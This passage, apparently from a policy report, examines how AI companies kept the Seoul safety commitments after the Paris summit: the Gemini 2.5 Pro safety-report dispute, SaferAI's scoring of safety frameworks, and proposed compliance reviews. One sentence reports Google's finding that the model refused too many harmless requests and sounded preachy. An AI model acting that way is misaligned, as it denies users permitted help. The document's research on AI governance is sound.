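The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the summit statement. Reuters reported that it did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, reported that it declined to give its reasons. Commentators reasonably inferred the reasons from Vance's speech, but the speech was not a critique of the statement.

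Britain gave several reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the country would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. Downing Street added that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

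Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The British explanation makes some sense as a complaint about omissions, since the government had spent two summits on biological weapons and cyberattacks and the statement mentions neither. But when a member of the House of Lords asked about the refusal five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the same two objections almost word for word and gave no example of the missing clarity. She mentioned the government's ambition to legislate on AI, but not the Seoul commitments, which Britain had helped to write.

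The UK and the US had both changed government since the Seoul summit. Rishi Sunak, who started the summit series, lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. Of the governments most invested in the Seoul commitments, only South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, signed the Paris statement.

### Two readings of Paris

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He was disappointed that it had not done more about the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work (Euronews, 2025). He wanted the next summit to focus on those risks, on keeping democracies in the lead and on the economic upheaval he expected. Amodei had an interest in the subject, since his company had written the first safety framework and markets itself partly on caution. But stricter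 expectations would also have applied to Anthropic.

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, found the declaration vague and unambitious and urged countries not to sign it. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that Paris was supposed to build on the promises from Seoul but "ignored them entirely". It also complained that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

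The Paris summit did not neglect safety entirely. Its statement notes the Seoul commitments, though faintly, and AISI and the OECD held their session on thresholds. The summit also had a working group on safety, whose chair, Agnes Delaborde, helped to introduce that session. The first full International AI Safety Report, which the ministers in Seoul had asked to have before the French summit, was ready. Transformer objected that the organisers put the report in a side event while company executives had the main stage. The evidence fits a summit where experts discussed safety but leaders mostly did not.

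Some critics were disappointed with Paris for reasons other than the Seoul commitments. An expert quoted by Euronews wanted more attention to unequal access to computing power, especially in the Global South. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats but still judged the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. A summit that satisfied these critics might have done no more to follow up the Seoul commitments.

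The organisers defended their approach by arguing that AI raises many problems at once and that most of the world had been absent from the earlier discussions. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the summit's working group on governance, made this case in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. The issues it listed included security, military use, the environment, competition, data protection and the survival of minority languages. Singh and Verdier also wrote of the need to prevent a race in which countries and companies lose sight of safety, and counted voluntary commitments as a form of governance.

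The claim about breadth is accurate. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, 27 joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, and 58 signed in Paris. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developer and have more immediate reasons to care about access, jobs and energy than about a company's threshold for biological risk. Signatories could also see the Paris statement as a continuation of the earlier summits' work. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes it as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

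The hosts could have kept all six priorities and still added a sentence asking late companies to publish their frameworks, so the wider agenda does not explain the silence about them. Some governments might have resisted, but nothing in the public record shows that anyone proposed such a sentence.

### What the summit did not take away

Nobody in Seoul had agreed to a review of the companies' frameworks, so the Paris summit had none to abolish. The hosts also had little desire to conduct one. Singh and Verdier's working group compiled a survey of existing AI governance initiatives, based on what the organisations behind them declared, but decided not to publish it because the rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations". The draft statement of 7 February included a sentence about this mapping work, but the final text does not. The survey did not cover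 individual companies' frameworks, but the same reasoning would have applied even more strongly to them, because checking whether Microsoft had tested a model properly is much harder than checking what an international organisation has declared about its own programme.

The Paris summit had no session in which each signatory presented its framework. Such a session would have made the gaps visible without anyone passing judgment. Mistral AI, the one French signatory, had not published a framework and might have had to explain this in front of its own government.

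The companies also escaped questioning by governments that were unusually well placed to do it. All six home governments of the original signatories were represented in Paris, and a minister from Abu Dhabi, Ottawa or Seoul could have pressed a company from their own country in a way that no foreign non-profit could. After the summit, questioning the companies was left mainly to groups such as METR and The Midas Project.

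The lack of a new deadline probably mattered most. In the statement's last paragraph, the countries look forward to a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics in Thailand and two other conferences, where they will follow up on "our commitments", meaning the governments' own. They do not mention the next summit in the series, which India was to host, and they set no deadline for overdue or revised frameworks.

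Companies rushed to publish frameworks just before the Paris summit, which showed that a deadline could be effective. The governments in Paris did not set a new one, and METR's list barely grew in the rest of 2025. This may be partly because the willing companies had already published, but the reluctant companies that remained were the ones that most needed a new deadline.

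## The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Journalists were the first to accuse it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Campaigners took up the accusation in the summer, and sixty British parliamentarians repeated it in an open letter in August 2025. The accusation remains the clearest attempt to hold a signatory to particular clauses of the commitments.

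### From the release to the letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, published that week, noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety" and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. Google had released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model and what dangers it found.

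On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. She said it would publish one at the full launch, after collecting feedback from a limited release. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier.

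Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card is about seven pages long, with a full page of benchmark scores and a five-row table of automated safety tests comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google said the main safety problems were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". It also said it had run the dangerous capability tests from its own safety framework, but gave no results and promised a separate report "soon". It did not mention testers from outside the company.

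On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the missing results. According to TIME, Google had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family followed in late June.

By then PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a moratorium on frontier AI development, had taken up the dispute. It demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration as the group's biggest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs, asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The group's British branch released the letter on 29 August.

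The signatories of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. Sixty parliamentarians had signed when it was published, and the later copy lists 63. Of these, 14 sit in the House of Commons, 22 in the House of Lords, and 27 in the devolved legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, which do not oversee the AI Security Institute.

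They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment so that it covers any model the public can use;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

### The charges against the wording

The critics relied on four different passages of the Seoul text. Transformer and the Fortune reporters quoted a promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". In AGORA's copy, this promise is in the preamble's list of good practices, not in the eight numbered paragraphs. The companies affirmed it, so it has some force, but it sets no deadline and does not mention risk assessments. Google published benchmark results on the day of the release, and the model's limitations and intended uses three weeks later. It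 therefore kept the promise as worded, though part of the information came late.

Google's compliance with paragraph VII, on public transparency about how a company implements the commitments, is harder to judge. For 34 days Google published no results from its dangerous capability tests, so nobody outside the company could see how it had applied its framework to its best model. But the paragraph does not require a report for each model. Google's White House pledge of July 2023 did require one for every significant public release, and Transformer put that pledge first in its complaint. Google could have cited the Seoul text's exception for commercially sensitive information, but it did not do so in its public replies. After the April update, the only remaining complaint was the delay.

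The letter is based mainly on paragraph VIII, under which companies explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their risks. PauseAI argued in a background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google "explicitly violated" this paragraph by not stating whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Nolan and Kahn had written more cautiously in April that Google was "potentially in violation".

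Google has a partial answer. Paragraph VIII concerns the process of assessing risks, so a general description might satisfy it. Google had described its programme for outside testers in a 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the newer models, adds that Google paid a small set of independent groups, who could use the model for some weeks but could not look inside it, and that Google's own experts then rated how serious the findings were. This explains fairly well how private testers were involved, but it does not cover governments, the first outsiders that paragraph VIII lists. Google gave no public answer about governments for five months. This charge has the best support in the text, although "explicitly" is too strong for a clause that sets no date and does not require a report on each model.

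The last charge concerns paragraph I, in which companies commit to assessing risks before deployment and considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI accused Google only of violating the spirit of that paragraph. Google consistently said it had run its own tests before the release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson later confirmed to TIME that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI, but only after 25 March, which the letter's signatories had not known. The spokesperson also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Late access for AISI matters more for safety than a late document does, because a government tester that finds a serious problem after release can no longer prevent the release. It is still not a clear breach of paragraph I, which refers to the companies' home governments, because Google's is the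 US government. The separate Bletchley promise on testing covered access before release, but the signatories did not invoke it in their letter.

The private testers may also have examined the model only after its public release. According to *Gemini 2.5*, they mainly tested a version labelled "Preview 05-06", apparently after its date of 6 May, and did not test the final version. Google had already referred to external testers in April, so some of them may have seen an earlier version. But neither the card nor the technical report describes an outside test of the model before its public release.

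### Google's reply and the argument over lateness

In April a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", as Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported. The company's reply to the letter was fuller. "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments," a spokesperson told TIME, adding that Google's models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Gemini 2.5, the spokesperson said, was "no exception". Fortune received much the same statement, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The statement is true if AISI tested the model at any time, and it leaves out the point in dispute, which was when. (TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February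 2024. It took place in May.)

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, also doubted that Google had broken its commitments. In an online discussion of the TIME article, he pointed out that a promise to report capabilities publicly "doesn't say it has to be done at the time of public deployment". He thought the same of the White House pledge. He acknowledged that Google might have broken paragraph I, depending on the facts and on what counts as assessing a risk.

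He also objected to the criticism's focus on public release and on Google. He thought most of the danger came from companies using powerful models internally, so the day of public release was a poor time to demand information. He ranked Google no lower than third among developers at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind. xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies and had picked Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

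Defenders of the letter replied that most people would expect promised transparency to come in time to be useful, and that a company that wanted two extra months should have asked for them. One took the late report as evidence that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release. After reading PauseAI's background document, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter too early. He agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, and added that perhaps he did not care much about these particular commitments.

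He was right about the wording, since the Seoul text sets a date only for publishing frameworks. But people normally read a promise without a date as allowing a reasonable time. One participant in the discussion preferred a month after release, because a deadline on the day itself might lead companies to rush their tests. By that standard, Google's test results came out a few days late, at 34 days. Its answer about AISI, at five months, was very late, since it required no further testing and a spokesperson could have given it in one sentence when Fortune asked in April.

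The delay is weaker evidence about the testing itself. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested in April that Google might not have finished its tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users. Doshi's account and the card, in which Google promised a detailed report only once per model family, fit the second explanation better, but neither rules out the first.

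Google's "experimental" label has little bearing on the dispute. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so the signatories had reason to ask for a definition, but paragraphs VII and VIII apply regardless of when a model is deployed. The label could have excused Google only from testing before release under paragraph I, and Google said it had done that testing anyway.

Stein-Perlman's point about internal use is a good argument for a different promise. A model can help someone steal data or speed up dangerous research inside a company months before the public hears of it, so a report on release day comes too late. But the Seoul text gives outsiders little basis for checking internal use, while anyone can compare a model's public release date with the date of its report.

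### Who could have ruled on it

Nobody had the authority to decide between these readings. The British government had the best opportunity to assess them, since it had co-written the commitments and AISI knew when it had received the model. But Feryal Clark did not assess Google's compliance in her two answers about the company in July, which came before the letter. Neither ministers nor AISI issued a ruling after the letter was published, and South Korea, the other host, does not appear to have commented.

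The United States, as Google's home government, had the strongest claim under paragraph VII to a private explanation. It is not publicly known whether Google gave American officials one. After Vance's speech in Paris, the Trump administration was unlikely to press Google for one.

AISI relied on developers for access, which gave it a practical reason to stay silent, as it had over the missing frameworks. In an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament in October 2025, a minister said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and worked both before and after deployment. Testing after release was therefore part of its ordinary work, so the late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was less unusual than the letter's supporters thought.

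In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament. The government was keeping confidential what paragraph VIII asks companies to explain. Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's account of its government testing with the government unless AISI chooses to publish its results.

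### What the pressure changed

The campaign got some information out of Google. The company did not answer Fortune's question about government testers in April, but it answered TIME in August, when the reporter had an advance copy of the letter. The emailed answer covered part of the third demand, for one model. Google's statements to TIME and Fortune did not address the other two demands, which were for a definition of deployment and a timeline for future reports.

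Earlier criticism may have hastened the April documents, but Google had told Fortune on 2 April that a report was coming, a week before the magazine published its article. Transformer had criticised the release before Google made that promise, so public pressure could have contributed to it too. Google might equally have been planning to publish the card and the update anyway.

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, is the best sign of a change in practice. The MP who asked about it in January assumed that AISI had received the model before release, and the minister did not dispute this, although his answer would have been the same either way. If the MP was right, Google gave AISI the model before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter may have contributed to the change, as may Google's growing ties with the British government, which announced a partnership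 with Google DeepMind in December 2025. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the House of Lords that the agreement was non-binding and included closer work with AISI on safety research.

Even on the most favourable reading, Google could give early access to one model and withhold it from the next without breaking any rule. The letter's signatories could embarrass the company, helped by an interested London press and a Google office in the city where they could demonstrate. The same methods would have had less effect on a company in Abu Dhabi or Beijing that had signed the commitments, or on one that already had a poor reputation for safety. The methods also worked only because Google had published enough for its critics to compare dates and find gaps. When the letter came out, Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation".

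## Two ways to check a safety framework: scoring and compliance review

The critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro relied mainly on dates, but researchers have designed two more thorough checks. The first is to score the text of a safety framework against a list of criteria, which anyone can do without the company's help. The second is a compliance review, in which the company lets an outsider in to check whether its staff follow the framework. By the end of 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, had scored all twelve published frameworks. Compliance reviews were still a proposal, though two companies had promised to commission them.

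### Scoring the text

SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. Its researchers marked each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

- risk identification: how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could cause harm;
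- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which measurable signs would show that it has reached the limit;
- risk treatment: which safeguards the company uses, and how it checks that they work;
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A framework gets zero if it does not mention the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% only for an exemplary treatment. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than an optional one ("we may consider"). The researchers weight the criteria by importance, and the overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49% on the four dimensions, which gives an overall score of 34%.

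That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI used a demanding standard, taken from industries that had decades to develop their practices. The researchers describe the criteria as aspirational.

They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received on each criterion, using the usual weights. It would score 54%, three times the median. This is good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, since each provision already exists somewhere, but weaker evidence that a single company could carry them all out. The 54% may also be too high, because taking the highest mark on each of the 65 criteria includes any marks that were too generous.

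The gap between the median and this ceiling was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the ceiling was 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could copy them. The ceiling in risk analysis was only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to set a tolerable level of risk for an AI model.

SaferAI considers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the frontier companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside that group got the best mark. The frontier companies may be able to learn from these others, but a company with weaker models can also promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon.

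### One criterion at two companies

The scores for external audits show how the marking works. G42 received 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance and outside expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic received 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the risks were under control. OpenAI received 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework.

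Ranking G42 above Anthropic is easy to defend. In the excerpts that METR reproduces, G42 also promises an annual external review of whether its framework is adequate, which Anthropic's clause does not. The exact marks are more debatable. G42 promised to seek expert advice only "as deemed appropriate", and SaferAI gave it 25% under another criterion partly because of that phrase. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as it discloses in a footnote. Readers can check for favouritism because the researchers published their quotations and reasons for all 780 marks. But no criterion tests whether an audit took place, so even a perfect mark would show only that G42 had made a strong promise.

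Scores also depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also covers what companies do beyond their frameworks. A score for a framework's text alone is therefore not a reliable guide to which company is safer.

### Elements that are present but weak

METR's comparison of the frameworks, updated in December 2025, records only which of nine elements each framework includes. The table below compares some of METR's counts with SaferAI's scores for the closest criteria, although the two groups defined their categories differently.

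| Element | Frameworks with the element, of twelve (METR) | Marks for the closest criteria (SaferAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 | 7% to 49% |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | 10% to 40% |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 0% to 74% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | at most 50% for thresholds in words; 10% or less at eight companies for thresholds in numbers |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 50% at four companies, 25% or less at the rest |

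All twelve frameworks mention accountability, but they describe very different arrangements. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates the final decision on safety to the chief scientist, and the company publishes guides and documentation for customers. Anthropic has a dedicated officer for its policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and a promise of outside review. METR's table counts both as accountability. It also counts xAI as having security for model weights, although SaferAI gave xAI zero for this because the company says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

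Not all nine frameworks with capability thresholds require dangerous capability tests. According to the excerpts in METR's comparison, Magic promises to add a full set of such tests to its policy once its models score above 50% on a coding benchmark. G42 starts with benchmarks related to each danger. If its model does worse on them than another company's model that is known to be below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Starting with benchmarks is sensible for developers whose models trail the leaders, and it saves money, but it lets a new developer adopt thresholds without running any in-depth tests.

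In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to score the conduct of 16 companies using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments, which companies had made from 2023 onwards, into 30 yes-or-no questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 54%.

A zero in this study meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Readers cannot tell from public documents whether each of the eleven had poor security or had good security that it didn't disclose.

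### How a compliance review would work

To tell them apart, someone has to look inside the company. Homewood and colleagues describe how an outsider could do this for safety frameworks, dividing the task into six decisions, beginning with who conducts the review.

The big four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have experience with compliance and confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research know how to test models but had never conducted a compliance review. The proposal therefore favours having an accounting firm lead the review and subcontract to an evaluation firm. One of the paper's co-authors works at METR, which could be hired for such reviews.

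The company must then decide what to show the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four layers:

- structural: organisation charts, board minutes and public documents, which show how the company intends to govern itself;
- procedural: internal reports and approval emails, which show whether the processes exist;
- operational: staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, which show how people work in practice;
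- technical: test results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

What a compliance review can establish depends on which records the reviewer sees. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, a reviewer with Google's internal test reports and approval emails could probably have established in an afternoon whether the tests were finished before the release, while one who saw only organisation charts and board minutes might have learned nothing about the timing.

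A reviewer also needs commitments specific enough to check. If a company promises only to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release, the reviewer has to decide alone what "accurate" means. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking this promise down into controls, such as naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a sample of the controls and records whether the company has put each one in place.

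The remaining decisions are what to publish, whether a bad result should delay anything, and when to hold the next review. The company could publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Nuclear power has a precedent for the bare statement. WANO, the association of nuclear operators, keeps the results of its peer reviews confidential, but a plant can disclose that it has had one.

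Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | accounting firm | accounting firm and evaluation firm | accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | structural | structural and procedural, with staff interviews | all four layers |
| Standard | the framework as written | a short list of controls | a full list of controls |
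| Publication | statement that a review took place | overall result; summary for selected outsiders | summary; detailed results for selected outsiders |
| Effect of a bad result | no delay | delay until a few key areas comply | delay until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | when the company chooses | every 12 months | every 12 months |

They think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version for a first review. The minimalist version would do little for anyone outside the company, which would pick the date, show the reviewer its plans, announce that the review had happened and continue as before. In the more ambitious version, the public would at least learn the result, and the company would have a reason to care about it.

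### Benefits, costs and false assurance

The main benefit of an audit is that people behave better when they expect one. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees improve their work beforehand and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Boards would also learn things that management might not report. Companies could see that their competitors were keeping their promises, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners. The research comes from other industries, though, and nobody yet knows whether its findings hold for AI developers.

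The most obvious objection is security, since a reviewer may see unreleased models, security systems and trade secrets, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed firms between 2000 and 2020, but it covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence about reviewers. Companies can also reduce the risk by using document rooms, vetting reviewers and recording which files they open. Anthropic had already let in outside auditors, who certified its information security.

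The cost of a review includes fees, lawyers and the time of managers and staff. Part of that cost is the same however small the company is, so a review is harder for a start-up to afford than for Microsoft. A rule requiring every signatory to be reviewed would therefore have been hardest on some of the companies that had not even published a framework.

False assurance is probably the worst risk, because a review that wrongly finds compliance is worse than no review. The company chooses and pays the reviewer, who has a reason to please it in order to be hired again. A firm that also sells the company consulting or model tests has even more business to lose. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a launch. Hiring a reviewer with no other business at the company and offering staff anonymous interviews would help, but the company would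 still be choosing and paying the reviewer.

### What Anthropic and G42 promised, and what followed

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised a yearly review of its compliance with the policy's main procedural commitments. According to METR's excerpts, Anthropic noted there that nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind before. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists appointing a responsible officer and updating the policy regularly as examples of such commitments in the original policy. An outsider can check these easily. The review clause did not require Anthropic to publish the result.

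G42 launched its framework on 6 February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). In its press release, G42 promised internal audits and annual external reviews of compliance. Its framework page adds annual transparency reports and a timetable that puts external collaboration in the phase after the first twelve months. Read literally, the promise of annual reviews meant the first was due by about February 2026.

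Neither company appears to have published the findings of a compliance review by October 2026. Both could have commissioned reviews and kept them private, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did so or broke their promises. One of the main reasons for having reviews was to give outsiders that assurance.

Anthropic has meanwhile changed what it asks outsiders to examine. In February 2026 it adopted a third version of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for external review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. These rules cover how reviewers are selected and what access they get. Reviewing a risk assessment is closer to an adequacy review than to a check of procedures, so it could be more valuable.

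Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request such reviews and approve the reviewer. This partly addresses the problem of a company choosing its own examiner, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance. Frequent revisions also make compliance harder to check. Anthropic issued at least six versions of its policy between October 2024 and July 2026, so an annual reviewer would first have to establish which promises applied when.

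### Whether reviews reward vagueness

A compliance review could penalize companies for making specific commitments. Naver promised to evaluate its AI systems every three months, and sooner if their performance increased sixfold, so a reviewer could tell if it missed a test. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so a reviewer could not fault xAI for breaking a commitment if it didn't use them. If reviews became common, companies would have a reason to word their frameworks as loosely as xAI's.

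Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a review of very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise. They suggest that reviewers list the commitments that were too unclear to check, and that companies replace optional clauses with conditions that trigger a specific action. Publishing the list would remove much of what companies gain by being vague. The minimalist version would not include one, though, because it requires only a statement that a review took place.

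Scoring is a better remedy because a company loses marks if it changes "will" to "may". SaferAI saw this happen when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during its study. Compliance reviews correct the main weakness of scoring. A company can earn high marks for detailed promises and then ignore them, as xAI did with Grok 4 after its framework promised to share test results.

The two checks complement each other only if the same company undergoes both and outsiders can see both results. So far, the public can look up scores for twelve companies but no compliance review results. A bad score also does a company little harm unless customers, staff or governments care about it.

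Neither check assesses the quality of the promises. SaferAI records whether a framework contains a threshold, but its researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A compliance reviewer accepts the threshold as written, so a company with a clear but reckless limit for biological risk could do well on both checks. G42's presumption about weaker models raises a milder version of the same problem, because a reviewer could judge G42 fully compliant without finding any in-depth test for dangerous capabilities. Judging whether that was acceptable would require an adequacy review, which would examine the models and the reasoning behind the thresholds.

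### What a summit secretariat would have needed

The hosts in Seoul could have asked a small secretariat to score the frameworks. Four researchers at SaferAI marked over 100 pages of text without needing permission from the companies. A secretariat would also have needed criteria that the governments accepted, a chance for companies to correct mistakes, and enough independence to give a company from the host country a low score. Half of the frameworks appeared around the week of the Paris summit, so the secretariat could not have finished in time for it, but it could have had scores ready for the next summit.

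A simpler first step was also possible. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part of it. Reports on the Seoul commitments would then have been due on 21 November 2024, the opening day of AISI's conference in San Francisco. The secretariat would only have had to provide a template and keep a list of who had replied.

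Compliance reviews would have required the companies' consent, and the Seoul text did not commit them to giving outside reviewers access. Each signatory would have had to agree to provide a common minimum of evidence, including internal records, and to let the reviewer write the published result. Instead of employing reviewers itself, the secretariat could have kept a list of approved firms, barred firms from reviewing companies with which they had other business, and published the date and overall result of each review. It would still have needed money for the smaller signatories, confidentiality agreements that worked in six countries, and governments willing to let foreign reviewers see their companies' most valuable technology. Later laws and the White House accord provide for some outside audits, but in 2024 a secretariat would have had to negotiate for all of this.

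## Which signatories acted after Paris

After the Paris summit, the Seoul commitments had no secretariat and no further deadline, so their spread depended on the companies. By the end of 2025, new companies had stopped signing. One signatory published its first safety framework late, and no others had followed by then. The largest developers kept revising their frameworks, but several of the revisions weakened the promise to pause.

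### New signatories and first frameworks

The UK government has added no company to its list of signatories since 7 February 2025. When checked in June 2026, the government's page still showed that date as its latest update. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives February 2026 for the last update, but the government's change log has no such entry, so the year is probably an error for 2025. The index also records that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed. Both develop general-purpose models on a large scale, and companies like them would have had to sign for the commitments to keep spreading.

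NVIDIA, which published by March 2025, is the only signatory known to have produced its first framework after the deadline. The framework did little for dangerous capability testing, since METR found that it had no capability thresholds and no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. The same nine frameworks had thresholds in March and in December, so the last company to add them was xAI, in the draft it published on the day of the deadline.

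In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026. It did not assess the other four, which may have published one since December.

Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its model weights, so its business customers decide how to deploy the models and which safety controls to build in. The objection is fair for safeguards that only work while a developer controls its model. It does not explain Mistral's missing framework, because the Seoul text has no exemption for open models and Meta's framework covers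 open releases.

IBM and Samsung also do not count as companies that acted after Paris, because METR described their existing documents in the same words in both versions of its index.

### Zhipu's delayed release

Companies also take safety measures that a count of frameworks does not include. On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced a new model, GLM-5.3, and said it would release the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported the delay for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told them that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

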